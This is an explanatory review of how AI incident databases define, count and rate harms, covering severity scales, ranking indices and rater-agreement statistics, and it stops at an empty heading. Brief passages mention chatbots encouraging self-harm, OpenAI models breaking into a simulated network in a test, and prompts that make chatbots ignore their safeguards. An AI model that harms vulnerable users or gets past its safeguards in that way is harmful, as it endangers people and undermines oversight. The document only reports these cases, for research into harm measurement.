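On 1 December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had two entries about what seems to be the same cyberattack on Canadian government networks. One of them also covered a separate British test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated company network. The monitor labelled this entry an incident, and the AI-generated explanation cited the test as the reason, even though no real network was attacked in it. The AIID normally excludes failures that occur only in testing. The hazards the monitor listed for the same day included a forecast that advanced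 AI could wipe out $500 trillion in asset values and a plan for a data centre in orbit.

The third collection, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), accepts submissions from the public, as the AIID does. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes AIAAIC's definition of an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public" and "causes or potentially causes harm". An event that only might have hurt someone can therefore count as an incident in AIAAIC, whereas the OECD would call it a hazard. The word "sudden" seems to exclude harms that build up gradually.

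### Current totals

In the first half of 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the AIID, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's monitor. The monitor has kept growing, from about 18,935 incidents and hazards on 10 November to about 19,533 three weeks later, or some 28 new entries a day. AIAAIC's total was already very different from the AIID's when Hoffmann and Frase compared the two in 2023. These differences don't show that one collection covers more harm than another, because the definitions differ and the OECD's total includes many duplicates.

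The MIT AI Incident Tracker sorts incidents from the AIID into the seven domains of the MIT risk repository. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, give the breakdown of its 1,498 incidents on 10 June 2026:

| Domain | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 | 38% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 314 | 21% |
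| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 | 16% |
| Misinformation | 196 | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 24 | 2% |

These figures depend heavily on who or what sorts the incidents. Rao and colleagues classified 4% of the AIID's January 2025 collection, or about 35 incidents, as socioeconomic and environmental harm. The much larger June 2026 collection has only 24 in that category. It is unlikely that many incidents disappeared, so the two efforts must have defined the category differently. Malicious use rose from 22% to 38% of incidents between the same two counts, and some of that increase may also come from differences in sorting. According to the AIID, its language-model tool for classifying incidents still makes mistakes.

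### One entry or thousands

An entry can cover one harmed person or a whole population. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) notes that the AIID has at least eleven incidents of wrongful arrest after faulty facial recognition. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) treats the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal, which hurt thousands of families, as a single incident. Counting entries would therefore make the arrests look like the bigger problem.

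Paeth and colleagues discuss why the Dutch case is hard to divide into separate incidents. An entry for each family would better reflect the amount of harm, but the families' losses all came from the same system and policy. Dividing the case by date is also difficult. It is unclear when the tax authority added the discriminatory component, and the harm continued long after the accusations because the state took many of the children into foster care.

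The AIID's editors classify a repeated failure as a "variant" if it is a separate event that involves the same system as a known incident and has similar causes and harm. For example, if two cars of the same model crash after the same braking fault, the second crash is a variant of the first. Editors can identify variants only if the cause is known, and Paeth and colleagues found that reports on car crashes often lack the technical details needed to tell one crash from another. If the system or mechanism is uncertain, editors usually just link the two records as related.

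A harmful act that is part of a campaign can end up in two records. The AIID has an entry for Russia's use of AI in disinformation against Western support for Ukraine, and another for a Russian deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. Atherton and McGregor allow such pairs if the smaller event has its own date, victim or consequences. The rule makes individual cases easier to find, but anyone adding up entries has to check for overlaps.

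Mengesha and colleagues show how much these choices can matter. They searched the OECD's monitor for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a suicidal or self-harming user in the United States, or failed to discourage one. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but only one case for 2024 and three for 2025 remained after they removed duplicates and general stories.

The AIID had far fewer matching entries, 2 for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But when the researchers had a language model estimate how many harms each entry covered, the total for 2025 was between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all came from two entries, one about an OpenAI statement on users who show signs of suicidal thoughts and one about chatbot characters that promote self-harm. So the figure for 2025 could be three, twelve or a hundred thousand, depending on the database and what one counts.

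Sidhu and colleagues list how to count recurring failures, as one incident or many, among the field's open problems. There may be no single right answer, because people looking for defects to fix need one record per defect, while those assessing the damage need to know how many people each defect hurt. A database could serve both groups by including a field for the number of people harmed in every record, if sources gave that number more often.

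### Which harms go unrecorded

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass to enter a database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it and make a record. The record must reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition. If a bank's scoring system wrongly refuses a freelancer a loan, the case may never pass the second filter, because her refusal letter doesn't mention the system. The losses multiply across the filters, so if each one let through half the cases that reached it (an invented figure), only one in 64 would enter the database.

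Atherton and McGregor expect the AIID to over-represent English-language reporting, wealthy countries and prominent companies. This is plausible because the database depends so much on what 123 people happen to read. The OECD's automated search gives some idea of the stories they might miss. Its entries for 1 December 2026 included a fake image that made an Egyptian actress look gravely ill, and a leak of 507 people's personal data from South Korean parole records. This evidence is indirect, since it doesn't show how many foreign cases the AIID lacks.

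*Slow harms.* Under the AIID's rules, editors usually file harm without a clear event as an issue, which is left out of the incident count. Hoffmann mentions harms that rarely take the form of incidents, such as AI's energy use, pupils' overreliance on AI and the effect of AI companions on human relationships. This probably helps explain why socioeconomic and environmental harms make up only 2% of the MIT export.

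A case from Chicago shows how long a slow harm can remain hidden. The police began using ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire, in 2016. It sent officers out about 70 times a day, so they took longer than before to reach people who had called 911. Nobody could have seen this pattern in a single late arrival, and a statistical evaluation established it only in 2024.

*Private harms.* Few people who talk to a chatbot about suicide tell a journalist. Mengesha and colleagues use OpenAI's figures on its own users to estimate that about 4 million US conversations in 2025 met their definition of harm. This assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, the AIID's 12 entries represent a very small share of the total.

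Harm can also stay hidden in routine administration. Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care people with disabilities would receive, and it miscalculated the hours for more than 19% of them. Recipients complained, but neither the agency nor the software company found the fault until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the program, according to Hoffmann. Where nobody could afford to sue, the errors might never have been found.

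*News attention.* Reports of AI incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to AIID data reported by TIME, partly because the media covered AI more. In the OECD's monitor, incidents attract more attention than before but make up a smaller share of all AI news, so the growth in AI coverage overall could explain much of the rise. Harm may also have grown, because wider use of AI would produce both more news and more harm.

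Media attention also shifts between subjects. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and finds that some are gaining a share of coverage while others are losing it. A theme may decline because the harm has become rarer or because it is no longer news. Hoffmann suspects that public debate about generative AI has caused misuse to be over-represented compared with less spectacular harm from systems that work as intended.

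### Using the records well

A well-documented entry can show that a type of harm happens and how it came about. A set of entries can also give a lower bound on the number of cases, but not a secure one, because the AIID records allegations and the OECD's monitor counts some events more than once. Mengesha and colleagues call it a "hard lower bound" on the grounds that the true harm can't be smaller than what has already been recorded. In the chatbot example, users who showed signs of suicidal thoughts also did not necessarily receive a harmful reply. The minimum of 10,014 harms is therefore unreliable. The individual cases left after checking by hand give a firmer, though very low, minimum.

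Incident counts alone can't show how common a harm is or which company's product is safest. Those comparisons also require knowing how often people use each system and how likely its failures are to reach the database. A company may have many entries because it sells many products. Atherton and McGregor point out that a company's total can also change without any new incident, when editors merge two records for the same company. A country or industry may have no entries because nobody is reporting on it.

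Hoffmann's study for CSET mostly uses the records for what they do well. She started from the more than 200 incidents that CSET had already examined in detail and looked for recurring patterns in how the use of AI led to harm. Because CSET had not chosen those cases at random, she then tested the patterns on a random sample of 200 incidents from the AIID, which had grown by over 50% in the meantime. She distinguishes six mechanisms:

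| Mechanism | How the harm comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer intends it | Apps that make fake nude pictures of real people |
| Misuse | A user intends it, against the developer's wishes | Forum users imitating celebrities' voices for hateful recordings |
| Attack on the system | An attacker manipulates the AI | Prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safeguards |
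| AI failure | The system makes errors or is biased | The Arkansas care algorithm |
| Failure of human oversight | The people in charge don't correct the system | Invalid results in an English test |
| Integration harm | A working system has bad side effects where it is used | Starbucks schedules that left staff with unpredictable hours |

The English test shows why the distinction is useful. A testing company used voice recognition to check whether the same person had sat the exam for several candidates. The software flagged 97% of the recordings, a rate that should have raised suspicion. Two members of staff had to agree before a result became invalid, but they invalidated more than half of the flagged tests, and the British government cancelled thousands of visas. Better software would have helped, and so would a reviewer who looked at the overall figures. Similarly, making ShotSpotter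 better at recognising gunshots would not have prevented the Chicago police's delays if responding to its alerts still took more officers than the force could spare.

These conclusions do not depend on how many such cases the database contains. In the random sample, 89 of the 200 incidents involved AI failures. Another 48 were either misuse or harm by design, but the sources had too little information about the AI to tell which. Hoffmann warns that the proportions may not match those in the real world. They also depend on her decision to treat borderline cases as unintentional unless there was evidence of intent.

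Her cases show that simple, single-purpose systems can cause serious harm, so rules that cover only the most powerful models would miss a good deal of harm. But the cases don't establish her claim that the risk of harm "correlates only weakly with model capabilities". To measure that correlation, she would have to know how many simple and advanced systems are in use, how much people use them, and how much of the harm from each kind gets into the news.

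## Rating how severe a harm is

A fatal crash and a chatbot's insult each add one to a count of incidents. Assessors rate how severe each one is with a severity scale, an ordered set of levels with a description of the harms that belong at each level.

CSET's annotators at first gave each case a single overall rating. On their scale, which the AI Incident Database displays, harm was "moderate" if it injured people without killing them or materially affected finances, property or civil liberties. Near misses counted too, so an event that hurt nobody could get the same rating as one that broke someone's leg. The rating alone didn't show which of these had happened.

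### Ten types of harm, five levels

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates each type of harm separately, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Its scale adds measurable criteria to CSET's taxonomy. The scale originally covered five tangible harms (physical harm, financial loss, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment) and five intangible ones (differential treatment, loss of privacy, toxic or malicious content, harm to democratic norms, and violations of human and civil rights). MIT has since added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true) and the sexual exploitation of children.

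A language model rates the harms. Simon Mylius, who developed the tool, explains on the AI Incident Database website that the model first summarises the reports on an incident and lists the harms they describe. It then rates the severity of those harms from the list alone, because commentary in the original articles had caused wrong ratings.

The version of the data Giudici and colleagues analysed has 30 ratings for each incident, three for each of ten types of harm. "Direct" harm is what the incident itself caused, "indirect" harm is a secondary effect, and "inferred" harm is what the rater concludes from the information about the incident. If a bank's system wrongly refuses a freelancer a loan, the extra interest she pays elsewhere is direct financial harm, and a contract she then loses for lack of cash is indirect financial harm.

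The research group MIT FutureTech published detailed descriptions of the severity levels for Saeri and colleagues' survey of experts. The table shows two tangible types of harm and one intangible type.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Differential treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to noticeable bias |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination |
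| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Systemic oppression worldwide |

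In Saeri and colleagues' scale for financial loss, "severe" ends at $10 billion and "catastrophic" begins at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level. The researchers knowingly left this gap. "Catastrophic" began at $10 billion in an earlier draft, which they tested by asking six experts to think aloud as they used it. Some of the risks in the survey already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year, so the researchers raised the threshold for "catastrophic" but didn't change the range for "severe". The scale for property damage has the same gap.

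The levels are also very wide. An accident that kills 150 people and an epidemic that kills 900,000 are both "severe". At the other end, someone who loses $9,000 has suffered "negligible" harm, even if that was all her savings. This matters where laws require reports only of serious harm. Because the tracker also assigns level 1 to incidents without any reported harm of a given type, a 1 for financial loss can mean a loss of $9,000 or no reported loss.

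### One case, ten ratings

The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal shows how the scale works in practice. Besides the false accusations of fraud, a rater has to consider the use of nationality to score families, the families' debts, and the many children placed in foster care. Using the survey's descriptions, a rater might reach the following results.

| Harm type | Rating | What the rater has to decide |
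|---|---|---|
| Physical | 1 | Whether to infer illness from the strain of debt |
| Infrastructure | 1 | Nothing difficult |
| Property | 1 | Whether to infer that families had to sell belongings |
| Financial | 3 | Whether to add the families' losses together |
| Environmental | 1 | Nothing difficult |
| Toxic or malicious content | 1 | Whether a false accusation is "content" |
| Differential treatment | 2 or 3 | Whether the discrimination was "systemic" or "institutionalized" |
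| Human and civil rights | 2 or 3 | Whether the families suffered "restrictions" or "violations" |
| Democratic norms | 1 | Whether an agency's abuse of power was more than a minor violation |
| Privacy | 1 or 3 | Whether using nationality to score people is a "breach" |

The financial rating depends on whether the rater considers each loss separately or the total, even though it seems the most objective. If 5,000 families had lost $8,000 each (invented figures), each loss would be negligible, but the total of $40 million would be substantial. The total seems the better choice here because the database treats the scandal as one incident, but a rating of 3 can then mean either one ruined company or thousands of households in difficulty.

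The privacy rating depends on whether the misuse of the families' data counts as a breach. A breach usually means that data reached someone who shouldn't have it, but the tax authority already had this data. A rater who counts the misuse as a breach has to choose level 3, because it involved identifiable data on more than 1,000 people; otherwise the rater chooses level 1.

The descriptions for discrimination and rights give the rater less guidance. "Systemic" discrimination is level 2 and "institutionalized" discrimination is level 3, though many people would use the two words interchangeably. Severe restrictions on the rights of thousands count as "minor" harm, while major violations of the rights of thousands count as "substantial". This wording probably helps explain why two expert reviewers reached only "fair" agreement on severity in the pilot study reported in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker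 June 2026 Update* (2026).

The ten types of harm don't include the distress of parents who lost their children, although this may have been the worst harm of all. The newer category of psychological harm would cover it. But as MIT points out, ratings of single incidents can't capture harm that builds up over many events, such as job losses. The survey's scale also left out harm to animals and AI systems. Saeri and colleagues asked experts who rated the welfare of AI systems to adapt the descriptions for human rights, and the experts found this hard.

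### Why the levels can't be averaged

The numbers 1 to 5 are ordinal, meaning that they rank harms by severity but the steps between them are not necessarily equal. For physical harm, the step from 2 to 3 is from serious injuries to the first deaths, while the step from 4 to 5 is from several hundred thousand deaths to more than a million.

Averaging severity levels treats the steps between them as equal, even though the steps represent very different increases in loss. Suppose one incident costs $5,000 (level 1) and another costs $200 billion (level 5). Their average level is 3, "substantial", which covers losses of $1 million to $100 million. But their average loss is just over $100 billion, which is catastrophic.

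The choice of numbers can also decide which of two systems looks worse. Suppose a regulator compares two driving systems. System A was involved in two incidents, both at level 3, and System B in three, at levels 2, 2 and 4. The regulator can number the levels 1 to 5, or give each level a number ten times as high as the one below, on the grounds that the harm grows much faster than the level.

| Numbers for the five levels | Average for A | Average for B | Worse system |
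|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 2.7 | A |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 4 | 4 | Neither |
| 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 | 100 | 340 | B |

All three rows keep the levels in the same order. B is worse if each level is more than twice as bad as the one below, and A is worse if each is less than twice as bad. The multiple should probably be large for financial loss, since the upper limit rises a hundredfold at each of levels 2, 3 and 4, but nobody knows what it should be for discrimination.

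Some comparisons of average severity don't depend on how the levels are numbered. If one system's share of incidents at or above each level is at least as large as another's, its average will be at least as high whatever numbers the levels are given. A and B don't meet this condition, because A has a larger share of its incidents at level 3 or above but only B has one at level 4. The regulator can therefore honestly report only the distribution of incidents across levels.

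Such averages are still common. Saeri and colleagues publish an average level for each risk. Three risks tie at 3.49, although the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5% for one of them and 16.6% for another.

Combining severity with frequency causes the same problem. Many organisations use a risk matrix, a table that combines a severity level and a frequency level into a rating such as "medium" or "high". *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) compares two fuel leaks, one that spills an ounce five times an hour and one that spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating. The small leak has negligible severity, so it is rated a medium risk, while the large one is rated high. But the small leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one.

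An AI system that makes many small mistakes could escape attention in the same way. If a billing assistant overcharges a million customers by $5 each, every case is negligible, but together they lose $5 million. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* also objects that organisations often choose the boundaries between "low", "medium" and "high" arbitrarily, for simplicity. Better boundaries would help, but the paper cites a proof that no matrix of ordinal levels can be fully consistent with the underlying quantities.

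### The AI Harmonics index

Two recent proposals are meant to rank types of harm using only ordinal ratings. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) proposes the AIH index, which runs from 0 to 1. Higher values are supposed to mark the types of harm that most urgently need attention.

To calculate it, one draws a curve for each type of harm, starting at the lowest level. For each level the curve moves right by the share of cases at that level and up by 1/M, where M is the number of levels. AIH is the area under the curve:

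AIH = ∫₀¹ ℓ(x) dx

Here ℓ(x) is the height of the curve at x. The area consists of one strip per level. The strip for level k is as wide as the share of cases at that level, and its average height is (k − ½)/M. Adding up the strips gives a much simpler formula:

AIH = (average level − ½) / M

The index treats the steps between levels as equal, because its formula numbers the levels 1, 2, 3 and so on and takes a rescaled average of those numbers. Vei and colleagues write that the index depends only on the order of the levels, but renaming level 9 as level 10 changes nothing only because the formula replaces any labels with these numbers. For the two driving systems, AIH is 0.50 for A and 0.43 for B, so A will always rank as worse, even for someone who thinks that each level is ten times as bad as the one below.

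The paper supports AIH by comparing it with the Criticality Index, an older cybersecurity measure. The two produce very similar rankings, but this is weak support because the paper proves that each can be calculated exactly from the other.

In their main experiment, Vei and colleagues rated the severity of a harm by the group it affected, not by how bad it was. They used 816 expert annotations of cases from the AIAAIC repository, which record the type of harm and the group affected. They ranked nine groups, with artists at the bottom, workers in the middle and the general public at the top, and used the rank as the severity. A bruise to a member of the public would therefore count as more severe than the death of a worker. Vei and colleagues describe the ranking as illustrative and let users replace it.

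Political and economic harms scored highest at 0.85, followed by physical and psychological harms at 0.73, and financial and business harms scored lowest at 0.51. Under the simpler formula, 0.85 corresponds to an average rank of about 8.2 out of 9. Political and economic harms scored so high because most of them affected the government or the general public, which have the two highest ranks.

Vei and colleagues tested how much their results depend on their choices. The ranking of harm types hardly changed when they swapped up to five randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring groups, and its top and bottom stayed roughly the same when they deleted 80% of the annotations at random. But they also calculated that the index for political and economic harms can be as low as 0.13 or as high as 0.86, depending on how the groups are ordered. The index is therefore stable if people roughly agree about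 whose harm matters most, but it can't resolve disagreement about that, because the ranking of the groups is one of its assumptions.

### Gini indices for several kinds of severity

AIH can also use ratings of the harm itself. In a September 2026 study, Giudici and colleagues applied AIH to the 1,498 incidents in the MIT tracker, separately for direct, indirect and inferred harm. They then combined the three types of harm using multidimensional versions of the Gini index.

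Economists use the ordinary Gini index to measure how unequally a country's income is distributed. It is 0 if everyone earns the same and approaches 1 if one person earns everything. It is calculated from the Lorenz curve, which shows what share of all income goes to the poorest 10%, 20% and so on. A Lorenz zonoid extends this curve to several quantities at once. Each possible subset of the observations is plotted as a point, using its share of the observations and its share of each quantity. The zonoid is the shape that encloses all these points. It shrinks to a line if the observations are identical and fills more space the more unequal they are.

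For each type of harm, Giudici and colleagues made a table with five rows for the severity levels and three columns for direct, indirect and inferred harm. Each cell contains the number of incidents with that rating. Their main formula is the relative distance-Gini index:

R = 1/(2dn²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ √( Σₛ (aᵢₛ − aⱼₛ)² / āₛ² )

Here n is the number of rows (5), d is the number of columns (3), aᵢₛ is the number of incidents in row i and column s, and āₛ is the average number per row in that column. The formula averages how much the numbers of incidents differ between every pair of severity levels. It gives 0 if the incidents are spread evenly over the five levels, and a high value if most of them are at the same level. A related index uses volumes instead of distances and gives almost the same ranking.

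The table compares five of the ten types.

| Harm type | AIH, direct harm | Relative distance-Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.359 | 0.359 |
| Privacy | 0.311 | 0.378 |
| Financial | 0.306 | 0.391 |
| Physical | 0.273 | 0.438 |
| Environmental | 0.250 | 0.461 |

The two rankings are exact opposites for these five types. Environmental harm comes last on AIH and first on the Gini index because almost all incidents have the same low rating. According to MIT, only one incident in the tracker is rated above 1 for direct environmental damage. The Gini index measures how concentrated the incidents are at one level. If every incident were rated 1 in all three columns, the formula would give 0.462, nearly the value for environmental harm. It would give the same value if every incident were rated 5, because it ignores the order of the rows.

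Giudici and colleagues warn that a high index value doesn't mean that a harm is more severe, more frequent or more important to society, or that it affects more people. They still suggest that the types of harm with the highest values may deserve a closer look when organisations decide what to mitigate. The index gives no reason to look more closely at environmental harm, but there may be other reasons, such as AI's energy use, which rarely appears in incident databases.

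AIH gives a more sensible order here, but it doesn't measure total harm either. If the number of incidents at every level doubled, both indices would stay the same. To estimate the total, someone has to measure actual amounts, such as deaths, days of illness or dollars, and decide how to add them up.

### Deaths, money and rights on one scale

Mylius avoids this problem in principle, because he intends the ratings only for comparisons within a type of harm. He doesn't claim that level 3 for one type is as bad as level 3 for another. In practice, people soon compare across types. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts who thought a risk could cause several types of harm had to use the highest level that applied. One of the tracker's ready-made charts also sums up each incident by its highest rating in any category.

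Such comparisons imply a price for a human life. If level 3 is equally bad for every type of harm, one death is as bad as losing $1 million, since both are at the bottom of the range. At the top, 99 deaths are about as bad as losing $100 million, so the price is again about $1 million. But at level 5, a million deaths correspond to $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. The draft threshold of $10 billion would have implied $10,000 per death. Presumably nobody intended any of these prices, or intended to value a life less in a larger disaster.

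Saeri and colleagues recognise that different kinds of harm are hard to compare on one scale. They ask how many deaths are equivalent to systematic voter suppression, and note that permanent authoritarian rule is placed at the same level as 1 million deaths but may be closer in severity to 100 million. They also suspect that some experts concentrated on financial loss because it is easy to quantify. They think a fair comparison would require a separate study in which experts agree on a severity scale.

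Economists have long used explicit prices instead. They value a death by what people pay to make their own death slightly less likely. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to reduce their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. This amount is called the "value of a statistical life", and US agencies use values of about this size when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The $10 million is ten times the price implied by level 3.

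Public-health researchers measure harm in health-adjusted life years rather than in money. One version, the disability-adjusted life year, adds the years people lose by dying early to the years they spend ill, weighted by how bad the illness is. If an AI system's error kills someone who would have lived another 40 years, the loss is 40 life years. If a chatbot's advice causes two years of depression, and the weight for depression is 0.4, the loss is 0.8 life years, so fifty such cases would be as bad as the death. The method puts physical and psychological harm on one scale, but it doesn't count the loss of a vote or of privacy when the person stays healthy.

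Critics object that such numbers obscure value judgments. Richer people can pay more for safety, so a government has to decide whether to value their lives more highly or use one figure for everybody. Counting a cure as a benefit means counting a year with the illness as worth less than a healthy year, which can make extending a disabled person's life seem less valuable. A total also obscures who bears the loss, since 10,000 people losing $100 each equals one person losing $1 million. The objection is strongest for rights, because once discrimination has a price, a bank can conclude that continuing to discriminate is worth the price.

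The usual reply is that decisions involve these trade-offs anyway. Suppose a county has one team of programmers and two faults to fix. One exposes the addresses of 50,000 people, and the other wrongly refuses benefits to 40 families, who lose $5,000 each. Whichever fault the team fixes first, the county has treated it as more urgent. The refusals cost $200,000 in total, so fixing the leak first makes sense only if exposing one address does more than $4 worth of harm. People can debate whether $4 is the right figure. That is harder if the county rates both faults as "substantial" and chooses between them without giving a reason.

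This reply is persuasive, but it doesn't follow that one set of prices is right for every decision. The $5,000 leaves out the humiliation of a wrongful refusal. If the refusals also fall mainly on one ethnic group, many people would say that the county must stop them first, whatever the totals are. A county can respect that view by ruling out some harms altogether and pricing only the rest. It can also list each type of harm separately and check whether its decision would change under different weights. If one fault is worse on every type of harm, the county can rank the faults without weights.

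## Testing whether raters agree

Two people who apply a severity scale to the same news report may choose different levels. If that happens often, an incident's rating depends on who rated it, and a rise in average severity from one year to the next may only reflect a change of raters. Researchers therefore ask several raters to judge the same cases independently and measure how closely they agree. Low agreement means that at least some of the ratings are unreliable, but high agreement doesn't make them correct, since raters can share a mistake.

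### Exact match and weighted kappa

The simplest measure is exact match, the share of cases for which two raters choose the same category. It counts all disagreements equally, so if one rater calls the harm from a fatal crash "substantial", it makes no difference whether the other calls it "minor" or "negligible". It also includes agreement by chance, because two people who rated incidents at random would sometimes match.

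Quadratic weighted kappa corrects for both problems. It compares the raters' actual disagreement with the disagreement one would expect if their ratings had nothing to do with each other:

κ = 1 − (Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

Here Oᵢⱼ is the share of cases that the first rater put at level i and the second at level j. Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, which is the first rater's share of ratings at level i times the second rater's share at level j. The weight wᵢⱼ makes a disagreement of two levels count four times as much as a disagreement of one. Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree, 0 if they agree as much as chance would produce, and negative if they agree less.

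The table is an invented illustration with two raters, ten incidents and the five severity levels.

| Incident | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Second rater | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Squared difference | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The raters match on seven of the ten incidents, so exact match is 70%. The squared differences add up to 6, an average of 0.6. The chance value comes from pairing each of the first rater's ten ratings with each of the second rater's ten. The squared differences of these 100 pairs add up to 308, an average of 3.08. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.6/3.08, or 0.81. If the second rater had given incident J a 4 instead of a 3, exact match would still be 70%, but kappa would be 0.91.

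### When most ratings are "negligible"

Suppose the same two raters now read ten milder incidents. Each rates nine incidents 1 and one incident 2, but they give the 2 to different incidents. Exact match rises to 80%, but kappa is −0.11, because the average squared difference is 0.2 and chance alone would give 0.18. The raters agree on most incidents only because both gave almost every incident a 1, and they disagree on both incidents that either of them rated 2.

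The same thing happens with real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* discusses two examiners who gave the same yes-or-no verdict on 53 of 60 eyes, or 88%. Because 52 of those 53 verdicts were "yes", unweighted kappa was only 0.18. If the matches had been split evenly between "yes" and "no", kappa would have been 0.77. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of language models as mental-health counsellors, a model and two human experts judged whether counselling dialogues were harmful. They agreed in 78% to 87% of cases, but kappa was between 0.33 and 0.39.

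AI incident records are prone to this problem because mild ratings are common. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, which shows CSET's early classifications, lists 83 incidents with a definite severity rating, 46 of them "negligible".

Kappa can be low even when agreement is high, which statisticians call a paradox. The low value is informative because a sample with almost no serious incidents contains little evidence that raters can recognise one. The better remedy is to test raters on a sample with enough serious cases and to publish the full table of ratings. A kappa of 0.5 on one set of incidents isn't necessarily worse than a kappa of 0.6 on another, since the mix of cases may differ.

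A single kappa for many categories can also hide poor agreement on one of them. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two annotators labelled how organisations had responded to AI incidents and reached an overall kappa of 0.76, but their kappa was 0.17 for responses involving protection against conflicts of interest. For this reason, *Measuring agreement among several raters* recommends calculating agreement separately for each category.

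### The MIT pilot

Users of the AI Incident Tracker need to know whether its language model's ratings resemble those of careful people. MIT tested this in a pilot study published in June 2026. The study used ten incidents, one from each of the seven domains in the MIT risk taxonomy and a second from each of the three most common domains.

Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports independently, using the same instructions as the models and no outside information. They classified each incident under five taxonomies:

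- the severity of ten types of harm
- the risk level under the EU's AI Act, from minimal to unacceptable
- the cause (three ratings per incident)
- the domain of risk
- the subdomain of risk

The reviewers then discussed their differences and agreed on a label for each rating. Eight language models, including the one the tracker was using, classified the same incidents, and the researchers compared the models' classifications with the agreed labels.

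Before their discussion, the reviewers had a weighted kappa of 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the EU risk level. On a widely used scale, these count as "fair" and "moderate" agreement. Several models matched or beat the reviewers' kappa for severity with the original instructions. On the EU risk level, however, four of the eight models (Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B) scored below zero.

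The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.6 read the explanations the models gave for their EU ratings, especially for ratings that differed from the consensus. It proposed five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human figures on all five taxonomies.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. A kappa of 0.31 means that the reviewers' weighted disagreement on severity was still 69% of what chance would produce, so a model can exceed that level of agreement and still be unreliable. Haiku 4.5 was among the models that exceeded it most clearly. But when the researchers ran each model three times on the same incidents, Haiku 4.5 was the least consistent, averaging 69% consistency over the five taxonomies, compared with 94% for Opus 4.6.

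The comparison also favours the models, because the researchers compared each reviewer with the other reviewer but each model with the consensus. Suppose that two reviewers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that they always reach the correct consensus after discussion. Before discussion, they will agree in 68% of cases, with both right in 64% and both wrong in 4%. A model that is right 70% of the time will match the consensus in 70% of cases and so beat the "human baseline", even though it is less accurate than either reviewer. A fairer baseline would be the agreement between the consensus and a third reviewer who had no part in it.

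The revised instructions need to be tested on new incidents. The clarifications came from errors on the same ten incidents that the researchers then used to judge the improvement. With only ten incidents, one changed answer moves exact match by ten percentage points, and the researchers tried six versions of the instructions. One version might score best by luck, or because a clarification fits a peculiarity of one incident and would cause errors on others. MIT acknowledges the problem and plans a larger study, with a set of human-reviewed incidents held back for checking.

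MIT tells users on the tracker's website that the model's agreement with expert consensus is comparable to the agreement between two independent experts. But the two experts agreed little on severity, and users who don't know this could easily find the comparison reassuring.

Mengesha and colleagues ran a similar check on a narrower task, deciding whether an incident matched a precisely worded question. Three people judged incidents for a question about injuries involving self-driving vehicles, and four did so for a question about chatbots and self-harm. The average kappa between people was 0.56 for vehicles and 0.68 for chatbots, while between people and a language model it was 0.69 and 0.81. But the model agreed with people much less (0.51) than people agreed with one another (0.80) on whether the specified kind of harm had occurred in the vehicle cases. The researchers call this a sanity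 check because it has too few pairs of raters to show that the model is as good as a person. They also suspect that one rater may have seen the model's answers, since that rater and the model agreed perfectly on the chatbot question.

### Double annotation at CSET

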